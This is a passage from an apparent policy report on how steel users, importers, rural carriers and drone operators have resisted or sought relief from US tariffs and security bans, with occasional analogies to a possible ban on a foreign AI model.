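In a simulation of the whole economy, the Commission also estimated that the tariffs cut the income of owners of capital by $294 million a year and the income of workers by $386 million, which the Economic Policy Institute converts into roughly 10,000 jobs. The tariffs raised $650 million a year for the Treasury, so the net loss was only $30 million, which is trivial for the United States. Supporters of tariffs often cite this small total, but it includes the $650 million, which steel users did not get, so their own losses could still be large.

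Lake and Liu's estimate is more careful than CITAC's. They compared local labour markets across the country (722, according to the American Economic Association) and found that places that relied more on steel as an input lost more jobs after the tariff process began, while places that made steel saw no noticeable gain. Adding up the local effects gives a loss of about 110,000 manufacturing jobs in 2003. The losses persisted until at least 2008, when the data end, mainly in places that specialised in steel-using industries or had few college graduates.

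This figure could still be too high. The method compares places with each other, so a national total requires assuming that places with no exposure lost no jobs. The effect also starts in 2001, when Bush had asked for an investigation but no tariff existed. Buyers may have acted early, as Lake and Liu's interpretation requires, but that year's recession may also have hit steel-using towns harder for reasons that Lake and Liu's controls, such as state trends and Chinese competition, miss. Hufbauer and Goodrich, of the Peterson Institute, had earlier estimated that 26,000 jobs were lost. The true number probably lies between their estimate and Lake and Liu's. Either would be below 1 percent of the 12 million jobs that CITAC attributed to steel-using industries.

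### Lasting damage to exporters

Cox studied exports instead of jobs. Bush's rates differed by product, so a firm that used one kind of steel might pay 30 percent more while another paid 8 percent more or nothing extra. To find out which industries used which steel, Cox collected over 70,000 requests for exemption from the later Trump tariffs, in which firms had named the exact steel they bought. Seneca Foods, for example, had asked for relief on tin-coated steel, so Cox counted canned food among the goods made with it. In this way, Cox linked 170 of the 171 steel products covered by Bush's tariffs to more than 1,200 goods.

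A rise of one percentage point in the tariff on an industry's steel reduced the American share of that industry's world exports by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.2 where steel was a large part of costs. An industry a quarter of the way from the top of the range of tariff exposure lost about one percentage point more of its world market than one a quarter of the way from the bottom. The losses lasted at least eight years after Bush lifted the tariffs. Exporters in Germany, Japan, France, Italy and Canada together gained about as much as American exporters lost.

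Cox's explanation is the customer's cost of switching suppliers. A foreign manufacturer that buys American machine parts has to find and test another supplier before it can leave. If a tariff makes the American parts expensive enough, the manufacturer pays that cost and switches to a German firm. It stays there after the tariff ends because going back would mean paying the cost again. American customers, by contrast, bought more imported goods while the tariffs lasted and returned to domestic ones as soon as the tariffs ended.

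These findings come from comparing more and less exposed industries, and they assume that firms used much the same steel in 2018 as in 2002. Cox checked this against official tables, which show that most industries' use of metals changed little. If the findings are right, users gain most by stopping a tariff before it starts, because some of the customers they lose do not return after repeal. Similarly, a software exporter could permanently lose clients who move to a foreign competitor during a temporary ban on a foreign AI model.

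### Why Bush lifted the tariffs

Bush had electoral reasons to listen to both steel producers and steel users. He had lost Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2000 and narrowly won Ohio and West Virginia (The American Prospect, *Marketplace December 3, 2003*, 2003), and steelworkers in such states were politically active. But the same states also had many companies that made things from steel. CITAC's estimates of job losses put Ohio, Michigan, Illinois and Pennsylvania among the seven worst-affected states. *Next Move in Steel* (Hufbauer and Goodrich, 2003) described Bush's choice as one between pleasing steel producers and further angering steel users.

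The European Union and seven other countries had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between governments. A country hit by a safeguard normally must wait three years before retaliating with its own tariffs. CITAC (2003) said in an October memo that the wait would no longer apply if the WTO's appeal body found the safeguard illegal. The EU already had a list of American exports to tax, and its tariffs would take effect five days after the WTO adopted the ruling. Lawyers for the steelmakers disputed this reading. The appeal body ruled against the United States in November, and Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December 2003. European retaliation was days away, according to The Nation's *Steeling for 2004*.

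The order of events suggests that retaliation determined when the tariffs ended. Steel users had campaigned against the tariffs since before they began, but Bush left them in place. He did the same after a WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in the spring of 2003 and after the Commission published its study in September.

The users' campaign still mattered because it gave Bush organised domestic support for a retreat that would otherwise have looked like giving in to the European Union. CITAC's lawyers also offered him a legal route. *Presidential Authority to Terminate Steel Safeguard Measures* (Leibowitz and Kamarck, 2003) argued that a president could end a safeguard because of "changed economic circumstances", the reason Bush gave in December. He also said the tariffs had achieved their purpose, and the mergers in the industry made that easier to believe. Retaliation without a domestic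 campaign might have produced a different result, and the 2018 tariffs give some idea of what it would have been.

### The tariffs of 2018

Trump used a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict an import if the Commerce Secretary finds that it threatens national security. The law requires neither a vote by the International Trade Commission nor a midterm review. Steel Market Update (2023) notes that the tariffs also need no end date, whereas a safeguard can last at most eight years. In March 2018 Trump set tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium from most countries.

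This time China, the EU, Canada, Mexico, Turkey and Russia did retaliate against the metal tariffs by taxing American exports, but Trump did not withdraw them. The United States instead negotiated exemptions with individual countries between 2018 and 2022. President Biden kept the tariffs, and when a WTO panel ruled against them in December 2022, his administration rejected the ruling.

Trump tightened the 2018 tariffs after returning to office, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026). In March 2025 he ended every country exemption. In June 2025 he doubled the steel rate to 50 percent, but kept it at 25 percent for the United Kingdom. Steel imports fell by 21 percent that year, to $25 billion. In mid-November 2026, *Mexico Steel Tariffs Seen Lasting 8+ Months* (Santos, 2026) reported that an S&P Global analyst expected the tariffs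 to last at least eight more months. When that report appeared, the tariffs had already been in force for longer than the law allows any safeguard to last.

The administration also extended the tariffs to goods made from steel, known as derivatives. In 2025 it let American companies ask for goods to be added, and it added more than 400 product codes in August. Until April 2026 the tariff on most of these goods applied only to the value of the metal in them. The importer of a $1,000 machine containing $200 of steel owed 50 percent of $200, or $100. Since then the tariff has applied to the full value, usually at 25 percent, so the importer would owe $250 on the same machine.

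This closes much of the loophole that had sent laptop assembly abroad in 1991. It also gives steel users different interests. An American maker of steel shelving pays more for its steel but, since June 2026, also has protection from imported steel racks. It might well gain overall, and it has less reason to join a campaign against the tariffs. A company that exports most of what it makes pays the higher costs but gets very little of the protection.

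### How a company got an exclusion

From 2018 to 2025 a steel user could also ask the Commerce Department to excuse it from the tariff. The process had four steps.

1. A company that used steel in the United States, for manufacturing or construction for example, or that supplied such users, filed a form for one precisely defined product. A different width or grade needed another form. The company had to state how much of the steel it used each year and what share of it American mills could not supply.
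2. The department posted the request online. Any American company or individual then had 30 days to object. Most objections came from steelmakers, which would say that they could make the product.
3. From September 2018 the applicant had a week to answer an objection, and the objector had another week to reply.
4. The department decided whether American mills could supply enough of the product, at the right quality and soon enough. It could also take national security into account. An approved exclusion usually lasted a year and covered a fixed quantity for that company alone.

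In a 2020 review, GAO counted more than 106,000 requests for exemption from the steel and aluminium tariffs up to November 2019. The Commerce Department rejected over 19,000 for errors or missing information. It approved about two-thirds of those it decided, and most of the requests it denied had drawn an objection. About three-quarters of the decisions were late. From late 2020, the department also exempted some products for all importers, so companies did not have to apply for them individually.

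Exclusions can weaken collective opposition even when nobody intends them to. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay $500,000 a year in steel tariffs, and a campaign for repeal costs $5 million. No firm would pay for the campaign alone. But requesting an exclusion costs perhaps $20,000 in staff time and legal fees, and with a two-thirds chance of success the request is worth about $333,000, so every firm applies. If two-thirds succeed, the firms' combined loss drops from $500 million to about $167 million a year. The successful firms now have cheaper steel than their competitors and would lose that advantage if the tariff ended.

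The firms most likely to win relief were those that bought steel no American mill made. They had the best public argument against the tariff, since it cost them money without winning any orders for American steelmakers. Giving them relief left the campaign against the tariff to firms that could have bought American steel but preferred not to, and the public had much less reason to sympathize with them.

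This argument rests on incentives, and it is hard to show that companies stopped lobbying once they had an exclusion. Delays in the process may also have irritated some of them into action. The process left a public record of who was paying the tariffs, and Cox later used it. In 2025 Trump ended the product-wide exclusions and began phasing out the company ones, saying that exemptions undermined the tariffs' aims. A users' coalition complained in Modern Metals' *Balancing act* that manufacturers now had no way to avoid inflated prices.

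Tariff relief has since returned in other forms. In 2026 Trump lowered the rates on a range of industrial and electrical equipment until the end of 2027, and a White House official said the changes could help manufacturers that the tariffs had hurt. *Trump says he signed proclamation to adjust tariffs on aluminum imports* (Singh, 2026) describes a programme he created in July for aluminium companies. A company that agrees to build or expand an American smelter can import a matching amount of metal on easier terms. Aluminium users with money to invest can therefore negotiate their own relief, while the others still pay the tariff.

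### Jobs under the 2018 and 2019 tariffs

Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to separate the ways in which the tariffs affected manufacturing employment. Flaaen and Pierce (2025), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, measured each industry's exposure to three effects:

- protection, the share of American purchases of the industry's goods that came from newly taxed imports
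- retaliation, the share of the industry's output that went to countries that had newly taxed it
- input costs, the share of the industry's costs that went on newly taxed imports.

Under the third measure, if steel makes up 20 percent of an industry's costs and newly taxed imports make up 21 percent of the American steel supply, the industry's exposure through steel is 20 percent of 21 percent, or 4.2 percent. Flaaen and Pierce then compared monthly employment in 76 industries with different exposures, after removing each industry's 2017 trend.

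| Effect | Change in manufacturing employment |
|---|---|
| Protection from imports | +0.3% |
| Foreign retaliation | −1.0% |
| Higher input costs | −1.8% |
| Total | −2.6%, or about 320,000 jobs |

The harm from higher input costs was six times the gain from protection, which is also the least certain of the three estimates. Steel processors and makers of boilers, tanks and forgings were among the most exposed to higher input costs.

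The estimate of 320,000 lost jobs covers not just the steel tariffs but all the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which applied to about $40 billion of steel and aluminium and $330 billion of Chinese goods. The study compares exposed industries with others, as Lake and Liu's does with places, and it stops in 2019. Industrial output showed no clear fall, which Flaaen and Pierce attribute to the record backlog of orders that factories were still filling. Their evidence that the tariffs reduced employment is stronger than their evidence for the exact number of jobs lost.

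Defenders of the tariffs argue on national-security grounds that employment is a poor test, because a country may accept fewer jobs in return for mills it can rely on in a war. The White House's *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* credits the tariffs with keeping American mills busier than they would otherwise be. But the tariffs have not brought steel jobs back. The industry employed 84,300 people in March 2026, 200 fewer than a year before, according to S&P Global.

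### Why the 2018 tariffs lasted

Electoral geography explains little of the difference. Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan mattered to Bush, Trump and Biden alike. Steelmakers and steel users also live close together, so a politician who courts steel counties is courting many steel users too. Flaaen and Pierce found a correlation of 0.73 between how much protection a county got from the tariffs and how much its input costs rose.

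Exclusions could better explain why the later tariffs lasted, but Bush granted them as well. His applied to products and helped everyone who bought them, while most of the later ones went to single companies, which does more to divide steel users. Even so, the 50 percent tariffs have survived without a general exclusion process. By December 2026, 21 months had passed since Trump ended the country exemptions, as long as Bush's tariffs lasted in total.

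The president's commitment clearly mattered. Bush had campaigned as a free trader, and the steel tariffs were an exception he could drop. Trump had made tariffs central to his politics and accepted retaliation that Bush had avoided. But presidential commitment cannot explain why the tariffs remained during the four years under Biden, who inherited them from an opponent.

Trump's tariffs probably outlasted Bush's because they had no end date. Bush's were set to shrink every year and end in March 2005. Biden could keep Trump's by doing nothing, and removing them would have meant a public break with steelworkers in Pennsylvania. Trump had also used a national security law, which made foreign objections easier to ignore because the United States held that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions. The steelmakers' trade association welcomed the April 2026 changes for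 securing the tariffs' "long-term durability", as SteelOrbis' *AISI applauds actions to maintain effectiveness and durability* reported.

A ban on a foreign AI model would have the same advantage if it rested on a national-security finding and had no end date. Its opponents would have to persuade a president to act, and perhaps the next president too. Companies that depend on the model would therefore do well to ask for an expiry date while officials are still drafting the rule.

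## Studies of lobbying by import-using firms across many industries

The disputes over sugar, chips, displays and steel are well documented partly because the buyers fought back. In other industries the buyers may have paid more without complaint, so these cases could make resistance look more common than it is. Economists and political scientists have studied how often users resist, using data on hundreds of industries and thousands of firms.

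### The Protection for Sale model

Olson's theory predicts which groups will lobby. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, took the lobbies as given and asked what tariffs they would get. In their model, each organised industry offers the government political contributions that depend on the tariffs it sets. The government then picks the tariffs that give it the best mix of contributions and public welfare. For a country too small to affect world prices, the tariff on an industry's product satisfies

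t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e), where

- t is the tariff rate, so 0.25 means 25 percent
- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not
- α is the share of the population with a stake in some organised industry
- a is the weight the government gives to a dollar of public welfare, compared with a dollar of contributions
- z is domestic output of the product divided by imports
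- e is the percentage by which imports fall when their domestic price rises by 1 percent.

An industry with a large output gains a lot from a higher price, so a high z raises the tariff. A high e lowers the tariff, because a tariff does more economic damage when buyers cut back sharply.

Suppose an industry with a lobby produces twice as much as the country imports (z = 2), e is also 2, and the government values welfare five times as much as contributions (a = 5). If only a negligible share of the population has a stake in organised industries, α is 0. The right-hand side is then 1/5 × 2/2 = 0.2, which gives a tariff of 25 percent, since 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Without a lobby the tariff would be zero. (When α is above zero, the formula gives industries without a lobby a negative tariff, meaning a subsidy for imports, which governments hardly ever offer.)

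Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American trade barriers from 1983 and found that they matched its basic predictions. But they also estimated that the government gave welfare 50 to 88 times as much weight as contributions. With a = 50, the tariff in the example would be only about 2 percent, so lobbying would hardly be worthwhile.

### Adding organised users

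The original model leaves out firms that buy the protected product as an input. The economists Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga extended it to let those firms lobby too. Ludema, Mayda and Yu (2021) call the similar case of organised consumers a straightforward extension of the standard approach. In a simplified version, α is 0, the producers have a lobby, and the users cannot pass higher costs on to their customers. The formula becomes

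t / (1 + t) = (z − q) / (a × e),

where q is the quantity of the input that organised users buy, divided by imports. When the price rises by a dollar, producers gain a dollar on every unit they sell and organised users lose a dollar on every unit they buy. The users will therefore pay to prevent the increase, and their offers partly cancel out the producers'.

In the example, domestic output is twice imports, so total supply is three times imports. If organised users buy half of that supply, q is 1.5, the right-hand side falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the tariff drops from 25 percent to about 5 percent. If they buy two-thirds, the tariff is zero.

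An economist who observed the 5 percent tariff but left the users' lobby out of the model would solve 0.05 = 2 / (a × 2) and conclude that a is 20, four times its true value. Some of what Goldberg and Maggi measured as concern for public welfare may therefore have been pressure from users. The size of this error depends on how much a tariff hurts the users. Sugar buyers pass on most of their extra costs, so they would offer less to stop a tariff than one would expect from the amount they buy.

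The estimates have other weaknesses. Researchers often measure protection by the share of imports that face quotas and similar barriers. The formula assumes that the government collects the extra money buyers pay, but under a quota foreign sellers may keep some of it, as Japanese chip makers did. Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann (2005), in *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing*, showed that ignoring this biases the estimates. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated an economy in which quotas simply follow import surges, but only in organised industries. The standard test still gave results consistent with Protection for Sale, so a good fit is weak evidence that lobbies buy tariffs with contributions.

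Exporters, as well as users, may oppose a tariff. *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy* (Gawande, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) presents a newer model, built around congressional districts, in which exporters are the main counterweight to industries seeking protection.

### Import duties and swing states

Politicians can also protect an industry to win its workers' votes, without any lobbying. The economist Khandelwal told Columbia Business School that his team found no evidence of industries lobbying for Trump's first-term tariffs, and pointed instead to voters in swing states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania.

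Bown, Erbahar and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Protection Along Supply Chains*, used swing states to study how protection affects the industries that use protected goods. They collected data on American antidumping duties, duties against foreign subsidies, and safeguards on Chinese goods from 1989 to 2020. They matched these measures to 392 manufacturing industries and used official tables to trace which industries buy from which.

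A simple comparison of industries would understate the harm that duties do to the firms using the imports. If Chinese tyre makers become more efficient, American carmakers get cheaper tyres and may hire more people. American tyre makers lose sales, which makes it easier for them to win a duty. Tyre duties would then seem to coincide with growth at carmakers, even if the duties were reducing employment there.

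Bown and colleagues therefore looked for protection that had a purely political cause. Swing states change from one presidential election to the next, and an industry concentrated in them becomes more valuable to a president seeking re-election. Filing a trade petition takes a lot of legal work, so an industry that knows how to do it can better exploit this advantage. So the researchers multiplied each industry's share of employment in swing states by the number of antidumping petitions it had filed from 1980 to 1987. This score predicted protection in presidents' first terms but not in their second, when they could not run again.

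They then used the score to estimate how this protection affected jobs under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama. Employment grew faster in protected industries and more slowly in the industries that bought from them. The net loss between 1993 and 2016 was about 177,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.1 million across the whole economy. The harm to users is the more robust finding, because a 2020 version by Bown, Conconi and colleagues found no significant job gains in the protected industries.

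The study also tested whether an industry gets less protection when its customers employ many people in swing states, as it should if presidents worried about steel users as much as they courted steelmakers. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant. Bown and colleagues suggest that workers notice a duty that protects their own employer more readily than one that raises its costs. The test measures where the users' workers live, not how hard the users lobbied, so organised users may still have had some influence.

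Such duties are also hard to remove once they exist. Officials review antidumping duties every five years, but the average American one lasts 12.

### Which firms opposed the China tariffs

Destler and Odell's *Anti-protection* (1987), a book on changing forces in American trade politics, discusses how import users respond politically to tariffs. Researchers gained much larger records of this activity from 2018, when Trump began putting tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices. The US Trade Representative published lists of goods to tax and invited comments on them.

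Lee and Osgood's *Firms Fight Back* (2020) used these comments and membership of public coalitions to identify opponents of the tariffs. Around 4,000 companies commented on the first three lists, and nearly 86 percent opposed the tariffs. The opponents were mainly firms that bought inputs from China or produced goods there. Firms that competed with Chinese imports did much less to support the tariffs.

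This is the reverse of the sugar dispute, in which the protected growers were better organised than the users. Osgood argues in *Vanguards of Globalization*, much as Olson would, that this happens because the gains from trade are concentrated in a small number of firms. The same could be true of AI if a few large companies account for most commercial use of a foreign model.

The comments show who objected, but they are no evidence that objecting worked, because the tariffs went ahead. They also leave out every firm that kept quiet, which is the main objection to studies of lobbying. Firms lobby when they expect it to matter, so the record may exaggerate both how widespread resistance is and how well it works. A dataset of tariffs also has the opposite bias, because it omits the cases where users stopped a restriction before it began.

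The study by Bown and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it measures harm through employment, whether or not the users complained. Dolan, Kubinec and colleagues (2025), in *Tariffs and corporate political activity*, approached the silent firms directly. They cite an estimate that only 1.73 percent of large American firms had publicly opposed Trump's tariffs. Some firms may have stayed silent because they did not know that a tariff had raised their costs. A small manufacturer that buys parts from an American wholesaler, for example, never sees a customs bill.

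To test this, the researchers surveyed managers between April 2019 and July 2020, recruiting most through Facebook advertisements and the rest through a Chamber of Commerce in one Midwestern city. The median firm had ten employees. All the managers read about the overall cost of the trade war. Some, chosen at random, also learned which of the industries supplying theirs had been hit hardest, how many of those industries' products were on the tariff lists, and the average tariff rate on them. Some got access to an online calculator for their own firm's costs. The managers could then choose to contact members of Congress, sign a petition, donate to a campaign or join a social media group.

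The extra information made no significant difference. About 47 percent of the firms thought the tariffs had hurt them, but only 29 percent showed interest in taking political action. Managers who described their firm as conservative were more likely to support the tariffs. A sizeable share of those who chose no action said they feared political backlash.

So a firm that stays silent may still be harmed, and telling it the cost may not be enough to make it speak out. However, the sample was not representative, and few managers opened the calculator. The paper reports 1,279 completed responses, but the groups it describes add up to fewer than 1,000. The result also cannot rule out a small effect from telling firms the cost. Fear of backlash is still likely to matter for Chinese AI models, since a company that defends its use of one has to reveal that use to its customers.

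### Who got exemptions from the China tariffs

Companies could also ask the Trade Representative to exempt a Chinese product. Officials said they would consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. An exemption usually lasted a year and was backdated to the start of the tariff. Unlike most steel exclusions, it covered every company that imported the product, so a successful applicant also helped its competitors.

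Companies filed 52,747 requests for tariff exemptions on the four lists of taxed goods. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 of them, all from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries. Officials approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent. An approval raised the applicant's share price by about 0.55 percent over five days, worth some $51 million to the median firm.

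Fotak and colleagues tested whether political spending changed the odds, allowing for company size, profitability, industry and type of product. They measured donations by each company's political action committee, which collects money from employees and gives it to candidates. They compared firms whose donations differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of approval |
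|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying expenditure | +2.15 percentage points |

Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents. Lobbying could also help applicants by giving officials useful information, but that does not explain why donating to Democrats would hurt an application to a Republican administration. They estimate that political spending produced a net 94 extra approvals, after subtracting the exemptions that applicants lost because of their donations. Most successful applicants would therefore probably have succeeded without political spending.

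The donations date from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, so companies could not have made them in the hope of an exemption. This partly answers the objection that firms spend only when they expect a return. However, companies still had to decide whether to apply for one, and the study covers only those that did.

The paper's result for products in "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan, is hard to believe. In the analysis, these products were 67 percentage points less likely to get an exemption, and according to a footnote, requests for them almost never succeeded. But in the paper's summary of the data, 62 percent of the approved requests are classed as covering products in the plan. The donation results also appear in a version of the analysis that omits this variable, so they do not depend on it.

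Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals of exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs. An inspector general oversaw those approvals, but the process for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. This comparison suggests that oversight limits favouritism, although the two programmes differed in other ways. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues warn that their findings come from a single administration.

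### Importers in court

A single importer can win a lawsuit even if thousands of others do nothing. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president act against foreign threats after declaring an emergency. The tariffs covered nearly every trading partner at a rate of at least 10 percent, and at one point brought the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

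Small companies brought both cases that reached the Supreme Court. Learning Resources and hand2mind, two educational toy companies with the same chief executive, sued in a federal district court in Washington. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade. According to Education Week (2026), these businesses included a wine importer, a plumbing supplier, a maker of women's cycling clothes and a seller of fishing gear. Both groups won in the lower courts, though the toy companies' injunction protected only those two companies.

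In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the majority found that regulating does not include taxing. The Court agreed with the toy companies that the tariffs were unauthorised, but ordered their case dismissed because they had sued in the wrong court.

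The ruling affected more than $130 billion in tariffs already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. But within hours the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows them for 150 days unless Congress extends them. Balbontin's *Comments to USTR Regarding Section 301 Investigations* (2026) describes how, by April, the administration was also investigating 16 economies under Section 301, the law behind the China tariffs. The importers had removed only one of the president's legal bases for tariffs. The steel tariffs rested on another, Section 232, which the Court distinguished from the emergency act because Section 232 explicitly mentions duties.

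A ban on a foreign AI model would be harder to challenge on these grounds. The emergency act expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions involving foreign property, and a ban does not raise revenue. A company dependent on the model would need a different legal argument from the one that won in February.

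## Bans on Huawei equipment and DJI drones

A security ban can stop a company from using equipment it already owns, whereas a tariff raises the price of its next purchase. Since 2019 the United States has restricted Chinese telecoms equipment, drones and biotechnology services, each time after many American users had come to depend on them. The users stopped none of these restrictions, but they obtained money, time and exemptions in amounts that varied widely between cases.

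### Huawei and ZTE in rural networks

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make radios and other equipment for phone and internet networks. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that their products were a direct threat to American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked, according to a 2026 report on Chinese AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee.

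The warning alone gave these carriers little reason to stop. A rural carrier has few customers to share the cost of each tower, so the price of radios matters a lot. If China used those radios to spy on Americans or disrupt their networks, most of the harm would fall on people other than the carriers.

In November 2019, the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred carriers from spending Universal Service Fund money on equipment from any company that posed a national security threat. The fund subsidises phone and internet service in places that are expensive to reach. The rule covered maintenance as well as purchases, so a carrier could not use the subsidy to keep its old Huawei radios running. The Rural Wireless Association, a trade group for small carriers, had opposed the rule, telling the FCC in 2018 that replacing its members' Huawei and ZTE equipment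 would cost $800 million to $1 billion.

In March 2020 Congress and the president went further, enacting a law that created a programme, known to carriers as "rip and replace", to pay for removing the equipment. Only providers with ten million or fewer customers are eligible, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*, a summary of the statute. Those with two million or fewer had priority.

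### Paying for removal

To get reimbursed, a carrier first estimated the cost of replacing its Huawei and ZTE equipment, using either the FCC's catalogue of typical prices or its own documents. After the FCC approved an amount, the carrier submitted invoices as the work went on. It had one year from receiving its first payment to remove, replace and dispose of the equipment.

Congress initially provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. The agency could therefore offer carriers only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs, and they had to cover the rest themselves or leave the work unfinished. Carriers repeatedly told the FCC that the shortfall was delaying them.

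In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC borrowed all of it the following March, raised the small carriers' allocations to 100 percent of their approved costs, and gave them a new deadline of 8 May 2026. But Level 3 Communications, a larger applicant that the FCC had earlier turned down for lack of money, got less than 30 percent of its approved costs.

By June 2026 the small carriers had certified 53 of their 126 projects (42 percent) as complete. The number had been 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The full funding had arrived and the deadline was close, and both probably contributed to the sudden rise. But each project counts equally regardless of the network's size, so the share of equipment removed could be well above or below 42 percent.

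Most carriers that missed the deadline received extensions because they persuaded the FCC that the delay was not their fault. In their latest updates, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent six months earlier. Part of this increase may be due to carriers that finish no longer sending updates. Other carriers blamed a shortage of workers, bad weather or slow permits.

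The FCC raised $3.572 billion in a June 2026 auction of radio spectrum and repaid the Treasury's loan in September, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* describes. The public still paid, because the auction money could have gone to something else.

Olson's theory helps explain why a government would compensate carriers. The approved costs average a little under $40 million a project, which is enough for a small carrier to fight over. The full $5 billion comes to a single payment of about $15 for each American, which almost nobody will lobby over. Compensation turned a concentrated loss into a diffuse one and gave the carriers a reason to campaign for a bigger budget instead of for the right to keep their Huawei radios.

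### The 2025 action against foreign drones

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest drone maker. Techdirt's *The Trump FCC's Chinese Drone Ban* (2026), an opinion piece that calls the restrictions protectionist, puts the market share of drones like DJI's at 70 percent. American users of these drones include farmers, surveyors, construction companies, police departments and power line operators.

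In September 2024 the House passed the Countering CCP Drones Act, which would have stopped the FCC from authorising new DJI models, but the Senate never voted on it. Three months later Congress settled for a provision in the annual defence act that gave security agencies a year to review DJI's equipment and required the FCC to restrict it if none of them did. This suited DJI's opponents, who no longer needed to win another vote.

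The FCC has power over drones because they contain radios, and devices that transmit generally need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. The agency keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and since November 2022 it has given no new authorisations to products on the list. On 22 December 2025, just before the deadline, it added every foreign-made drone and critical drone component. *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025), by lawyers at the firm Wiley, describes this as a surprise. The FCC relied on a finding by security agencies that foreign drones could be used for surveillance and data theft.

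Existing users lost little at first. Shops could keep selling any drone model that was already authorised, and owners could keep flying the drones they had bought (FCC, 2025). Letting existing users continue while barring new products or new users is called *grandfathering*.

The agency then narrowed the ban. In January 2026 it exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared and drones with enough American content, at first until the end of the year, and in a July fact sheet it announced a longer exemption (FCC, 2026). In June it also took toy drones off the list, after the Pentagon found that "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" did not threaten national security (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*). Manufacturers can also ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security to approve a particular model.

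### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop sales of some drones that it had already authorised. A rule it adopted in October 2025 lets it ban the import and sale of a device without cancelling the authorisation, so people who already own the device can still use it legally.

The first proposal, on 17 July, covered equipment from nine companies, including the farm drone maker XAG (full list in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). Several were suspected of selling DJI products under other names (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*). A ban on named companies is easy to evade if a new company can sell the same drone.

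Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed a second ban, based on what a drone can do. It would cover all foreign-made drones on the list that the agency considers "military-grade", which means any drone that

- weighs 55 pounds or more at takeoff
- can spray pesticides
- carries a thermal camera
- carries LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with a laser
- has a design suited to carrying military equipment
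- flies in coordinated swarms, including those in light shows.

Docking stations, where drones land and recharge automatically, would also count. The FCC gave a military reason for each category. For example, thermal cameras can find people hiding in the dark, and sprayers could spread chemical or biological weapons. But fire departments also buy thermal cameras to find people in the dark, so a rule based on capability cannot separate military from civilian uses.

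The FCC expected little economic harm. It reasoned that most drone operators fly for fun and do not need such equipment, and that American companies already make more of the expensive models than of the cheap ones. It also expected the ban to attract investment in domestic factories. The agency's chairman has spoken of $5 billion in new investment, but DroneXL's *Spray Drone Group Seeks FCC Carve-Out as Westborough Votes to Ban Pads* points out that the supporting footnotes mix money raised, a company valuation and five-year pledges.

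### Who objected

Pilot Institute's *We analyzed all 3,824 comments the FCC received on the drone ban* covers every filing with readable text. Of these, 3,770 opposed the ban as proposed and 16 supported it, according to DroneXL (2026). More than a quarter of the comments arrived in the last three days, after the FCC had refused to extend the deadline. Pilot Institute sells training to drone pilots and so has a stake in the outcome, but the filings are public and the margin is too wide for bias in how it classified them to matter much.

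Commercial UAV News reported that about three-quarters of the objectors rejected the ban outright, while roughly another 20 percent supported the security goal but thought this rule went too far. As with the hypothetical safety rule discussed earlier, the people the ban might protect hardly took part, so the count is a much better measure of users' anger than of the ban's merits.

Commenters repeatedly raised cost. According to DroneDJ, Chip Fornaris, who inspects roofs in Louisiana, told the FCC that his thermal drone had cost $6,000 and that a comparable American one could cost around $20,000. He said he would have to go back to climbing ladders or close his business. Sheriffs and a group representing spray drone users asked for exemptions. The proposal exempts purchases for the federal government but not for local police or fire departments. Kyle Nordfors, who opposes the ban, argued that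 drones had helped save 25 to 30 lives and cut searches from four and a half hours to under an hour, and that no American model could match them.

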